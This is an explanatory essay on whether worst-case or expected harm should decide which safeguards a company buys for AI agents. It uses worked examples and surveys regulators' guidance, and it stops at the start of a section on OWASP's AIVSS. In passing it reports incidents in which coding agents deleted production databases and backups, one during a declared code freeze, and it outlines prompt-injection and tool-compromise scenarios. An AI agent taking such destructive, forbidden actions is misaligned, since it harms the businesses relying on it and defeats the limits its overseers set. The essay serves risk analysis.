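# Worst-case harm or expected harm as the guide to safeguards for AI agents

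## How can the two rules rank the same safeguards differently?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or changing files. Experts have not agreed on one definition, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Companies now use agents to answer customers, make payments and maintain software. When a model only produces an estimate, a person can usually catch an error before it causes damage, but an agent often acts without anyone checking first, so a wrong refund, for example, gets sent.

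A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm from an agent, such as a spending limit, a human approval step or a backup. Safeguards cost money and slow the work down, so a company has to decide which to pay for first. Under the worst-case rule, it pays first for whatever most reduces the largest harm its agent could do. Under the expected-harm rule, it weights every harm by its likelihood and pays first for whatever most reduces the total. The two rules rank many safeguards in the same order, but they reverse the order of some.

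### The terms

Severity (many risk managers call it impact) is how bad a harm is if it happens. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within some period, which below is always a year. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible harms, of likelihood times severity:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

For a harm that happens many times a year, p is the average number of times.

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan in much this way, multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would not recover and by the amount owed. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, applied that formula to agents. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach.

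Reach is everything an agent's action can affect, and security engineers often call it the blast radius. Nagaraj and Lee count it in records, accounts, systems or dollars. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice risk in the middle of a task. It divides reach into how many people or objects an action touches directly (one recipient, or every employee) and how much else depends on the object it touches (a personal draft, or a company-wide email template). In the figures below, severity already includes reach. A $2m data leak costs that much partly because of how many records the agent can open.

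Irreversible harm, such as the leak of a dataset, is harm that no later action or payment can undo. Nagaraj and Lee fit this into the same formula by discounting severity for recoverability, which is the chance that someone notices the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose a company notices 90% of its mistaken $1,000 payments in time and gets half of those back. Recoverability is 0.45, so the average mistake costs $550. Recoverability is zero for an irreversible harm, so its full severity counts.

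The worst case is the most severe harm among the outcomes that the company treats as possible, and different people might list different outcomes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a more concrete version for agents, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can bring about before anything else has to make an independent decision. A company can work this out from the agent's permissions without any probabilities, provided that it knows what those permissions really are.

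### Ranking hazards is not ranking safeguards

A safeguard's value is the harm it removes, which may be most of the hazard or almost none of it. A company that ranks dangers by size and spends on the largest first can therefore end up buying safeguards that remove little harm.

Two risks can look about equally dangerous and still differ in how much experts expect safeguards to reduce them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds. Competitive racing between AI developers scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, with a 17% chance of catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses). Concentration of power scored 3.47 and 18%. When the experts imagined that governments and organisations had made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts"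 against each risk, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for racing but only to 11% for concentration of power. The starting percentages are uncertain by about five points or more either way, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so different experts may have had different measures in mind.

Saeri and colleagues also cite the risk-management standard ISO 31000 for the advice that organisations should spread their effort in proportion to expected harm. That works if a dollar spent on any hazard removes about the same share of it, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

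In 1986 and 1987, about 75 managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the risks that 31 environmental problems still posed. A committee of scientists and other experts then reviewed the exercise, and the first recommendation in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". Besides comparing the problems, the agency had to find out whether there were cost-effective ways to reduce each risk, and then choose the best of them. A very large problem can therefore rank low if nobody knows how to reduce it.

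### One agent, three safeguards

Take an invented company whose customer-service agent can do harm in three ways.

- **(A)** It makes 200 wrong refunds a year at $500 each. That is $100,000 a year.
- **(B)** It has a 2% yearly chance of leaking customer data, a $2m loss. That is $40,000 a year in expectation.
- **(C)** It has a 0.1% yearly chance of deleting the company's production data (the live data that the business runs on) together with the backups, a $50m loss. That is $50,000 a year in expectation.

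The company can choose among three safeguards. They cost the same, and it has money for one.

| Safeguard | What it does | Expected saving per year | Worst case afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, refund check | Stops 80% of wrong refunds | $80,000 | $50m |
| S2, leak filter | Halves the chance of a leak | $20,000 | $50m |
| S3, permission removal | Takes away the permission to delete backups, which ends C | $50,000 | $2m |

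Under the expected-harm rule the company buys the refund check. Under the worst-case rule it buys the permission removal, and the other two safeguards are worth exactly nothing to it. It could stop every wrong refund, or cut the chance of a leak to one in a million, and the largest loss on its list would still be $50m. (A stickler might define the worst case as a year in which everything goes wrong at once, which comes to $52.1m. The refund check then takes $80,000 off that, and the leak filter still takes off nothing.)

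Even after the permission is removed, the worst-case rule gives the leak filter no credit. The worst case is then the $2m leak, and the filter halves its probability without reducing the harm it would do. A cap on how many records the agent can open would count, because it would limit the size of the leak.

The two rules also justify spending very different amounts on the same safeguard. A company that looks only at expected harm will pay up to $50,000 a year to eliminate C, which has one chance in a thousand of happening. A company that minimises its largest possible loss, counting the cost of the safeguard as part of that loss, will pay up to $48m a year.

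If the budget covers two safeguards, the rules mostly agree. The expected-harm rule favors the refund check and the permission removal, while the worst-case rule favors the permission removal and gives no preference for the second safeguard. So in this example the rules conflict over what to buy first and what to skip when the budget is tight.

A fourth option at the same price is a line in the agent's instructions telling it never to delete backups. Suppose this cuts the chance of C by a tenth. Somebody who ranked hazards by severity might well fund it, because it targets the most severe hazard on the list. But it comes last under the expected-harm rule, since it saves $5,000 a year in expectation, and it is worthless under the worst-case rule, since it leaves the worst case at $50m. Whether a real instruction would do better than a tenth is an open question, but at least one case is discouraging.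 Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to production systems.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argued that buying several safeguards by working down a ranked list fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when their effects are uncertain and correlated, and that the buyer should compare whole combinations instead. Safeguards that overlap cause a similar problem. A copy of the backups that the agent cannot reach might be worth nearly $50,000 a year alone, but it adds almost nothing against C once the permission has been removed. The refund check, the leak filter and the permission removal each act on a different harm, so their savings add up.

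### The probability that decides it

The expected-harm ranking depends on a single number. The permission removal saves p × $50m a year, where p is the yearly chance of C, and it overtakes the refund check when

p × $50m > $80,000, that is, when p > 0.16%.

If the agent has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying the business's data, the refund check is worth $30,000 a year more than the permission removal, but at 0.2% the permission removal is worth $20,000 more. To choose between them, the company has to know whether its agent will destroy the data once in 1,000 years or once in 625.

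Nobody can measure that directly. To be 95% sure that the yearly chance was below 0.16%, the company would have to run the same agent under the same conditions for about 1,870 years without a single deletion. An AI developer with thousands of customers could collect that many agent-years quickly, but those customers give their agents different permissions and keep different backups, and the model changes long before the count is complete. Nagaraj and Lee see the same problem with agents in general, because harmful actions are rare, their rates drift, and attackers work to make the old rates useless. Small changes in the setting matter too. When Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on rewritten scenarios, removing the chance to intercept an action before it ran made 52.3% of the previously safe cases unsafe.

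Real incidents are of limited help in estimating how likely C is. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, reports that a coding agent deleted the data of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Techzine reported that the agent had used an access token meant for a limited function, but that the token carried broad permissions on the company's cloud platform. The incident shows that C can happen and that removing the permission addresses the right problem. It also shows that a worst case based on the permissions PocketOS thought it had granted would have been wrong. But it doesn't provide a rate, because nobody has counted the agents that held a similar permission last year and deleted nothing.

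The $50m figure is also uncertain. The OECD entry records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss at PocketOS, while PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well thanks to the cloud provider. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* covered another case, in which an agent deleted the production database of the course platform DataTalks.Club and the cloud provider restored it within 24 hours. If the invented company could count on similar luck and C would cost it $20m instead of $50m, the break-even probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.4%.

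The worst-case rule is attractive because it does not require p. The company needs only a list of outcomes and a rough idea of which is the most severe. But under this rule the company must ignore p even when it knows something about it. If the chance of C were one in a billion, removing the permission would save an expected five cents a year, and the pure worst-case rule would still rank it first. Formal decision theory has several rules for choosing without probabilities, and not all of them are this extreme.

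Both rules appeal to sensible people. The EPA's advisers told the agency to pursue the greatest risk reduction, but they also wrote that some risks are so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that the agency should treat action as "a kind of insurance premium" and start before the data are in. The invented company's managers are also drawn to both rules, but they have a less respectable reason to prefer the refund check: they can watch wrong refunds fall. If they pay for the permission removal instead, there is a 99% chance that they will see no benefit after ten years, because the deletion would not have happened anyway.

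The ranking can also change while the rule stays the same. Suppose next year's model makes half as many wrong refunds. The refund check now saves only $40,000 a year, the break-even probability drops to 0.08%, and removing the permission ranks first under both rules, although nothing about the deletion has changed. But a company will probably give a better agent more customers and wider permissions, which raises refund losses again and adds possible outcomes, some of which nobody has priced. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that faster progress in AI favours structural prevention, such as removing the permission, but the numbers in their mathematical model are only illustrative.

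## Why multiply likelihood by impact, and when does the product mislead?

When a company faces many independent losses, buying the safeguards that remove the most expected harm per dollar keeps its total loss close to the smallest possible, because good and bad luck average out. Suppose one safeguard saves a certain $1,000, while another at the same price has a 1% chance of saving $150,000. The certain saving turns out better 99 times in 100. But if the company faces 1,000 independent choices like this one, always taking the 1% chance saves more in total about 87% of the time, and over 10,000 choices it almost always does.

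This only works if the losses are independent and the company survives each of them. The invented company's wrong refunds plausibly meet both conditions. If they are independent, an average of 200 a year at $500 each will cost between about $86,000 and $114,000 in 95% of years, so $100,000 is a good estimate of what the company will pay each year. Deletion of the production data will cost either nothing or $50m in any given year, never the $50,000 average. If a $50m loss bankrupts the company, there are no later years over which to average it.

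Expected harm also puts different hazards on one scale, so managers can compare a stream of wrong refunds with a data leak that may never happen. And it gives them a reason to stop spending on remote hazards, since multiplying even a huge loss by a tiny likelihood gives a very small expected harm.

### Annualised loss expectancy and FAIR

Security engineers have multiplied likelihood by impact since at least the 1970s. They call the expected harm from one threat over a year its annualised loss expectancy. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* defines it as the loss from a single incident times the number of incidents a year, and recommends dropping any control that costs more than it saves. Reed's *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1977) described the calculation to US federal agencies, and the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*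 (1979) turned it into a procedure with lookup tables.

The guideline asked for very little precision. Agencies rounded each impact to a power of ten, from $10 to $100m, and each frequency to a similar scale running from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. Here is the invented company on those scales:

| Harm | Expected harm per year | Rounded impact | Rounded frequency | Exposure in the 1979 table |
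|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong refunds | $100,000 | $1,000 | Once a day | $300,000 |
| B, data leak | $40,000 | $1m | Once in 30 years | $30,000 |
| C, data deletion | $50,000 | $100m | Once in 300 years | $300,000 |

This is good enough to separate B from the others, but not to choose between A and C. The National Bureau of Standards expected that, and told agencies to refine particular figures if necessary when they selected safeguards.

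The guideline also explained how to estimate the frequency of events with no history. Suppose that between 100 and 1,000 people know how to redirect a payment cheque without anyone noticing. Somebody will probably try it more often than once in 30 years but less often than once in ten days. That leaves once in three years or once in 100 days, depending on how many people know the method and how honest the workplace is. The estimate is a guess, but someone who disagrees can identify which assumption is wrong.

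The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* sets out a later and more careful method, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). An analyst describes one loss scenario, then estimates how often it will happen and what each occurrence will cost. If the analyst can't estimate the frequency directly, they split it into how often something threatens the asset and how likely the threat is to succeed. The cost includes the direct loss and any further losses when customers, regulators or the press react.

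Every estimate is a range that the analyst is 90% sure contains the true value. To check this, the analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls in the range and a wheel that pays $1,000 on 90% of spins. An analyst who prefers the wheel has made the range too narrow. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws random values from the ranges thousands of times, and each draw gives one simulated year of losses. The average of these losses is the company's expected harm. The simulation also gives the company other figures, such as the loss that only one simulated year in ten exceeds.

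The Open Group adds two warnings about misleadingly low averages. A risk is "fragile" if losses are rare only because a single control prevents them. It is "unstable" if losses are rare only because the threat is rare and nothing would stop it. The deletion is unstable as long as the agent holds the permission. However, the Open Group also tells analysts to pick reasonable, probable scenarios and avoid "speculative, highly improbable" ones, so an analyst who follows the standard might drop C from the list before multiplying anything.

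### Counting a severe loss for more than its price

Multiplying dollars by likelihood treats the fiftieth million lost as no worse than the first. Expected-utility theory doesn't require this. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some scale of value, called utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. Cox mentions maximising expected utility as one way to follow the common advice to choose the set of safeguards with the greatest benefit.

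A popular scale is the logarithm of wealth, which treats every halving of wealth as equally bad. If the invented company is worth $60m, a 0.1% chance of losing $50m is as bad for it as a certain loss of about $107,000. It should therefore buy the permission removal before the refund check, which saves $80,000. If the company is worth $100m, the same chance is only as bad as a certain loss of $69,000, so it should buy the refund check first. The order changes when the company is worth about $78m. A company can therefore multiply by likelihood, accept that C has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and still deal with C first.

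If the company is worth exactly $50m, C would wipe it out, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The company would then pay almost everything it has to eliminate C, however unlikely C is. The worst-case rule looks extreme because it leads to the same behaviour. People accept small risks of death, for example when they cross roads, so a scale with a floor is probably more realistic. But the theory doesn't determine where the floor should be, so two companies that agree on every probability can still rank the safeguards differently if they disagree about how bad ruin is.

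### Coloured grids

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact on short scales, such as 1 to 5, instead of multiplying dollars by probabilities. They then look up the pair of ratings on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Some multiply the two ratings, which The Open Group rejects because a 5 is most likely not five times as severe as a 1. The 1979 guideline avoided this problem because its ratings stood for powers of ten and agencies added them. The refunds rate 3 for impact and 6 for frequency on its scales, and the deletion rates 8 and 1. Both pairs add up to 9, which matches their equal exposures of $300,000. Multiplying the ratings would give 18 for the refunds and 8 for the deletion.

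In a 2008 mathematical analysis, Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The project-management blog Eight to Late (2009), which works through the proof, points out that ranking errors are possible even when likelihood and impact are unrelated. When more likely hazards tend to be milder, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking.

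For example, suppose a grid splits likelihood and impact at 0.5, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A hazard counts as low if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is above 0.5, and high if both are above 0.5. Suppose also that likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75.

| Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
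| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Along this line, every hazard rated low is larger than every hazard rated medium. The grid therefore gets all of these comparisons wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

In a passage that the information company Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox wrote that matrices can be "very useful" if likelihood and impact are positively correlated, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. The correlation is negative for the invented company, whose most common harm is its mildest and whose rarest is its most severe. I expect many real agents to look similar, since a company that often suffered its most severe harm would soon change the agent or go out of business.

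A better-designed risk matrix helps a little. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a grid whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, which the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study with members of the public, people who used this grid to judge which risk was worse got 11 out of 18 questions right, compared with the nine expected from guessing if each question offered two risks.

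### Many small chances

An agent that takes 1,000 actions has 1,000 opportunities to do harm. If each step carries the same independent chance h of a harmful action, the chance that a step is harmless is 1 − h, and the chance that all T steps are harmless is (1 − h)ᵀ. So

chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h = 0.001, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A company that measures a 99.9% safety rate per action and then uses 0.1% as the likelihood for a whole 1,000-step job will underestimate that likelihood by a factor of about 630.

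The growth is slightly less than proportional at first (9.5% rather than 10%) and then falls further behind, because some jobs contain two or more harmful actions and the formula counts each job once. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but mistakenly describe the growth as faster than proportional.

Whether the formula is right depends on the harm. The company can lose its production data only once, so for C it needs the chance of at least one harmful action. Each wrong refund costs money, so for refunds it needs the expected number of harmful actions, which is h × T. Over 1,000 steps, that is one harmful action on average.

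Real steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 1% of jobs include a poisoned document that raises h to 10% per step, and that every other job is perfectly safe. The average h is still 0.001, but the chance of any harm over 100 steps falls from 9.5% to about 1%, and the average bad job contains ten harmful actions. Expected refund losses are the same as before, but they are concentrated in 1% of jobs.

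### Multiplying averages

Estimating likelihood and severity separately can also mislead when risk is concentrated in a few sessions. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 in 97% of sessions, and a 50% chance of losing $100,000 in the other 3%, perhaps because someone is attacking it. Averaged over all sessions, the likelihood of a loss is 2.47% and its potential size is $3,970. Multiplying these averages gives about $98 a session, but the actual expected harm is about $1,510.

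The true figure is about $1,510. The ordinary sessions contribute 0.97 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.70, and the bad ones contribute 0.03 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,500. The product of the averages is too small by a factor of 15 because losses are larger in the sessions where they are more likely. If they were smaller in those sessions, the product would be too large. An illustrative simulation by Nagaraj and Lee shows a smaller gap of the same kind, with a product of $838 against a true figure of $1,775.

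The multiplication works if the severity is the right one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, defines severity as the average loss when a failure has happened and caused harm. In the example, that is about $61,000, and 2.47% of it is $1,510 again. A company with incident records can calculate this severity by averaging losses over the incidents instead of over all sessions. FAIR analysts can make the original mistake too, because FAIR treats its factors as independent within a scenario. The Open Group tells them to analyse threats separately if their frequencies or capabilities differ a lot, which would put the 3% of bad sessions in their own scenario.

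Srivastava notes that expected loss, even when calculated correctly, can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario for each high-consequence harm, with no probability attached, to see whether the organisation could withstand it.

### A clean record

The likelihood of a harm that has not happened yet is the hardest number to estimate. If an agent's true rate of harm is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without harm, we can say little more than that the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to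 surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster in a procedure.

The bound falls slowly as clean trials accumulate. Srivastava gives the exact counts as 29 clean trials to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. AI safety tests are often smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 prompts. The largest test suite in its review has 2,100 prompts, and even a perfect score on it is consistent with a rate of 0.14%. Agents need more testing because each step of a job can cause harm. To keep the chance of harm in a 1,000-step job below 1%, the chance per step, h, has to be below about one in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 clean steps.

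These bounds also assume that somebody would have noticed the harm and that the trials resemble real use. A leak that nobody notices goes into the record as a clean session. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thorough the search for harm was before interpreting a zero. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that its bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test. Attackers who adapt are a further problem, as Brown and Cox (2011) argued about terrorism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

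Newer statistical methods can help with failures nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next input causes a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, so a developer can stop testing once the bound is low enough. In its simplest form, the method requires independent inputs from a fixed distribution. It also bounds only the likelihood of an unseen failure, while expected harm depends on the failure's severity too.

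Putting the upper bound into the product as a precaution can overstate expected harm. Suppose the invented company has watched its agent for ten years without a deletion. The exact 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is 26%, which makes the expected harm from C about $13m a year. That figure is high mostly because ten years is a short time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in decisions, and says it is better to be "candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds, and that comparisons become incoherent if one option gets a bound and another gets an ordinary estimate. The company would make this mistake if it compared a measured rate of wrong refunds with an upper bound for deletions.

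A model update can reset the count to zero. Srivastava proposes listing what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a major model update invalidates test results that depend critically on the model, and a minor one requires rerunning the tests. These are suggested defaults, and nobody has tested whether they improve decisions. A developer that replaces its model every three months needs about 7,500 comparable agents running at once to show, before the next replacement, that the yearly chance of C is below the break-even 0.16%. Evidence that the cloud platform blocks the deletion of backups doesn't depend on the model, so it can remain valid after an update.

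### Rough numbers against no numbers

Defenders of estimation can accept all this and still ask what the company should do instead. If the company compares the two safeguards by expected harm and buys the refund check, it is assuming that the chance of C is below 0.16%, even if nobody writes that down. Recording the assumption lets colleagues challenge it.

Using a range instead of a single best guess can also change which safeguard comes out ahead. Suppose the company's best guess for C is 0.1% a year, and it is 90% sure that the true figure lies between 0.01% and 1%. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 0.27%, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones lower it. The permission removal then saves an expected $133,000 a year and beats the refund check, even though the best guess alone favours the refund check.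 With a narrower range, from 0.05% to 0.2%, the saving is about $55,000 and the refund check stays ahead.

Some decisions stay the same even when the estimates behind them are far off. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* gives the example of an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day and emails them about security problems. It estimates the expected loss from defamatory or threatening emails at $6m to $12m a year. Requiring a person to approve each email, along with a few other controls, cuts that to less than $50,000 and costs $80,000. The example assumes 2.5 bad emails a week, but its rate of one per 200 checks gives 2.5 a day. Correcting this error makes the loss without controls five to seven times larger, depending on whether the agent works weekends, which strengthens the case for the controls. The $50,000 estimate is harder to believe, because each bad email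 costs at least that much in the example, so the reviewers would have to let through less than one a year.

The choice between the refund check and the permission removal is more sensitive to error, because changing one probability by a factor of two reverses it. The wheel can test whether an analyst believes a range, but not whether the range is right. Analysts can practise by estimating the wingspan of a Boeing 787, one of The Open Group's examples, and then look up the answer, but they can't look up how often an agent would destroy a company when it has not yet done so. When two analysts can't resolve a disagreement, The Open Group suggests running the analysis both ways to see whether the result changes much. If one analyst gives the wide range above and the other gives the narrow one, the two analyses lead to different safeguards.

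## Which rule does current guidance for AI agents follow?

Most regulators, security agencies and AI developers that have published relevant guidance define risk as some combination of likelihood and severity. But when they decide which safeguards an agent needs, they mostly consider how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Few ask for an estimate of how often the damage would happen, and hardly any explain how to weigh a rare disaster against a frequent minor harm.

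### The definition on paper

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them, and for most purposes nobody has to, because the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and attaches heavier duties to a list of high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must then estimate its risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the largest general-purpose models, the Act presumes a "systemic risk" once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability that doesn't account for the likelihood of harm.

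The invented company's customer-service agent would probably fall outside the high-risk list even though it could cause a $50m loss, because the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, not the company's finances.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk in nearly the same way in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. But NIST also tells organisations that face catastrophic risks to halt development or deployment safely until they can manage those risks, and it sets no minimum probability for halting. Its newer work includes an AI Agent Standards Initiative and a draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI, which the law firm Baker Botts dates to December 2025 in *When AI Agents Misbehave*.

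### What "low-risk" means

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026, co-written with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't define "low-risk", which could mean that harm is unlikely or that any harm would be small.

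The first reading has some support, since the agencies also describe suitable tasks as "repetitive" and "well-defined", and an agent probably makes fewer mistakes on those. But most of the document fits the second reading better. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and privileges govern what an agent can do much more than how often it goes wrong. They also warn that lapses in managing privileges can turn the impact of a buggy agent from minor to catastrophic, and since the bug is the same in both cases, only the severity differs.

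In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker then compromises a "low-risk tool" connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The tool may well have been harmless by itself, but to judge its risk the company would have had to look at everything the agent could reach.

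The invented company can keep its agent's permission to delete backups if "low-risk" means unlikely to cause harm, since the chance of deletion is only 0.1% a year. If "low-risk" means limited in impact, the company has to remove that permission before the agent can qualify, and even then the agent's access to customer data probably disqualifies it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do tell organisations to classify actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". Their rules for human approval then drop likelihood. A person should approve an action if its impact is high or it is difficult to reverse, and the examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. (The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, takes a similar line on prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.)

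The agencies end by telling organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This advice is close to the worst-case rule, but the agencies don't claim that likelihood is irrelevant in principle, and they intend the advice to last only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They give it because current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so an organisation can't rely on a low measured failure rate.

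The document lists roughly 100 recommended practices, from cryptographic identities to rate limits, but doesn't specify which to adopt first, so a company that can afford five of them gets very little help in choosing.

### Singapore's two lists

IMDA is more explicit. It calls risk a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each:

| Factors that raise impact | Factors that raise likelihood |
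|---|---|
| A use that tolerates little error, or critical business processes that depend on the agent | More autonomy to decide how to do the task |
| Access to sensitive data, especially with memory that lasts between sessions | More complex tasks, with more steps or harder judgements |
| Access to external systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Exposure to external systems, which makes attacks easier |
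| A wider scope of action, such as writing to a database instead of only reading it | An outside supplier whose agent the company can't fully see or control |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | A more complex system, such as several agents that hand work to each other |

External access is in both columns, so connecting an agent to the open web raises both the chance of harm and its size. IMDA doesn't say how to combine the factors, so two companies could fill in the table identically and still rank their agents differently.

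The next step in the framework depends much less on likelihood. IMDA tells companies to limit what the agent can reach by giving it only the tools and data the task requires, making it follow fixed procedures, and running risky work in a closed environment. It prefers access controls that prevent the agent from calling a tool over instructions telling it not to. By that standard, the invented company should remove the permission rather than rely on the line in the agent's instructions.

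In one of the framework's case studies, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any transfer above it. The company can therefore cap the payroll loss from a single run without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

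IMDA also wants human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, this requires approval for a $5 refund just as it does for deleting the production database. Elsewhere IMDA suggests requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more practical. But if the invented company set that amount at $1,000, all 200 of its mistaken $500 refunds would go through without approval.

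Dayos, a business software company in another of the case studies, left likelihood out of its scoring. It scored each type of IT request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- **Tier 1, 60% of requests.** The agent handles password resets and similar requests with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
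- **Tier 2, 30%.** The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- **Tier 3, 10%.** The agent doesn't touch production deployments, security changes or changes to permissions.

An agent that got 9,999 out of 10,000 production deployments right would still be placed in Tier 3 on these questions, although Dayos says it will reconsider as safeguards improve. The scores also depend on what counts as reversible. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset doesn't take back whatever the impostor has read.

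### A minimum score on both scales

Under a framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, even a severe risk requires no controls if its likelihood is too low. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe this Agentic Risk and Capability framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. An organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, and sets a minimum for each. Only risks that reach both minimums require controls.

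In one worked example, a research agent has 38 applicable risks, and the thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 and 5, so it requires controls. After this filter ten risks remain, with 17 controls between them. (The example isn't entirely consistent. Two of the ten risks in the main text's list fail the thresholds in the appendix.)

This approach follows neither the worst-case rule nor the expected-harm rule. A catastrophic risk (impact 5) with a likelihood of 3 drops out, while a moderate risk (impact 3) with a likelihood of 4 stays in. The worst-case rule would rank the catastrophic risk first. So would multiplying impact by likelihood, a rough measure of expected harm, since 5 × 3 is more than 3 × 4.

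At the invented company, wrong refunds are frequent but each does trivial harm, so they might score 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The data leak might score 4 and 2, and the deletion 5 and 1. With these scores, none of the three would meet the thresholds, and the company would conclude that it needs no controls for an agent with $190,000 a year in expected harm and a worst case of $50m.

The company might avoid that conclusion if it rated likelihood the way Khoo and colleagues do. Their second example is a coding agent that could delete files or database tables. They rate the likelihood 4 because tools such as Replit's have failed this way before, though they also call the failure "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". Their rating seems to depend more on whether a failure has already happened than on how often it happens. By that standard, the company could also rate the deletion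 4 and it would pass, but a severe harm with no precedent still would not.

An organisation can set the likelihood threshold to 1, which turns the filter into a test of impact alone. The framework also has some protections for irreversible actions. Its mandatory controls include human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible tool actions, and versioning or "soft delete", which lets people recover data the agent has removed. But these controls are attached to particular risks, so an organisation may never apply them if it has already filtered out those risks.

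### One AIVSS score, step by step

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guidance, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for the severity of software vulnerabilities, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the vulnerability worse.

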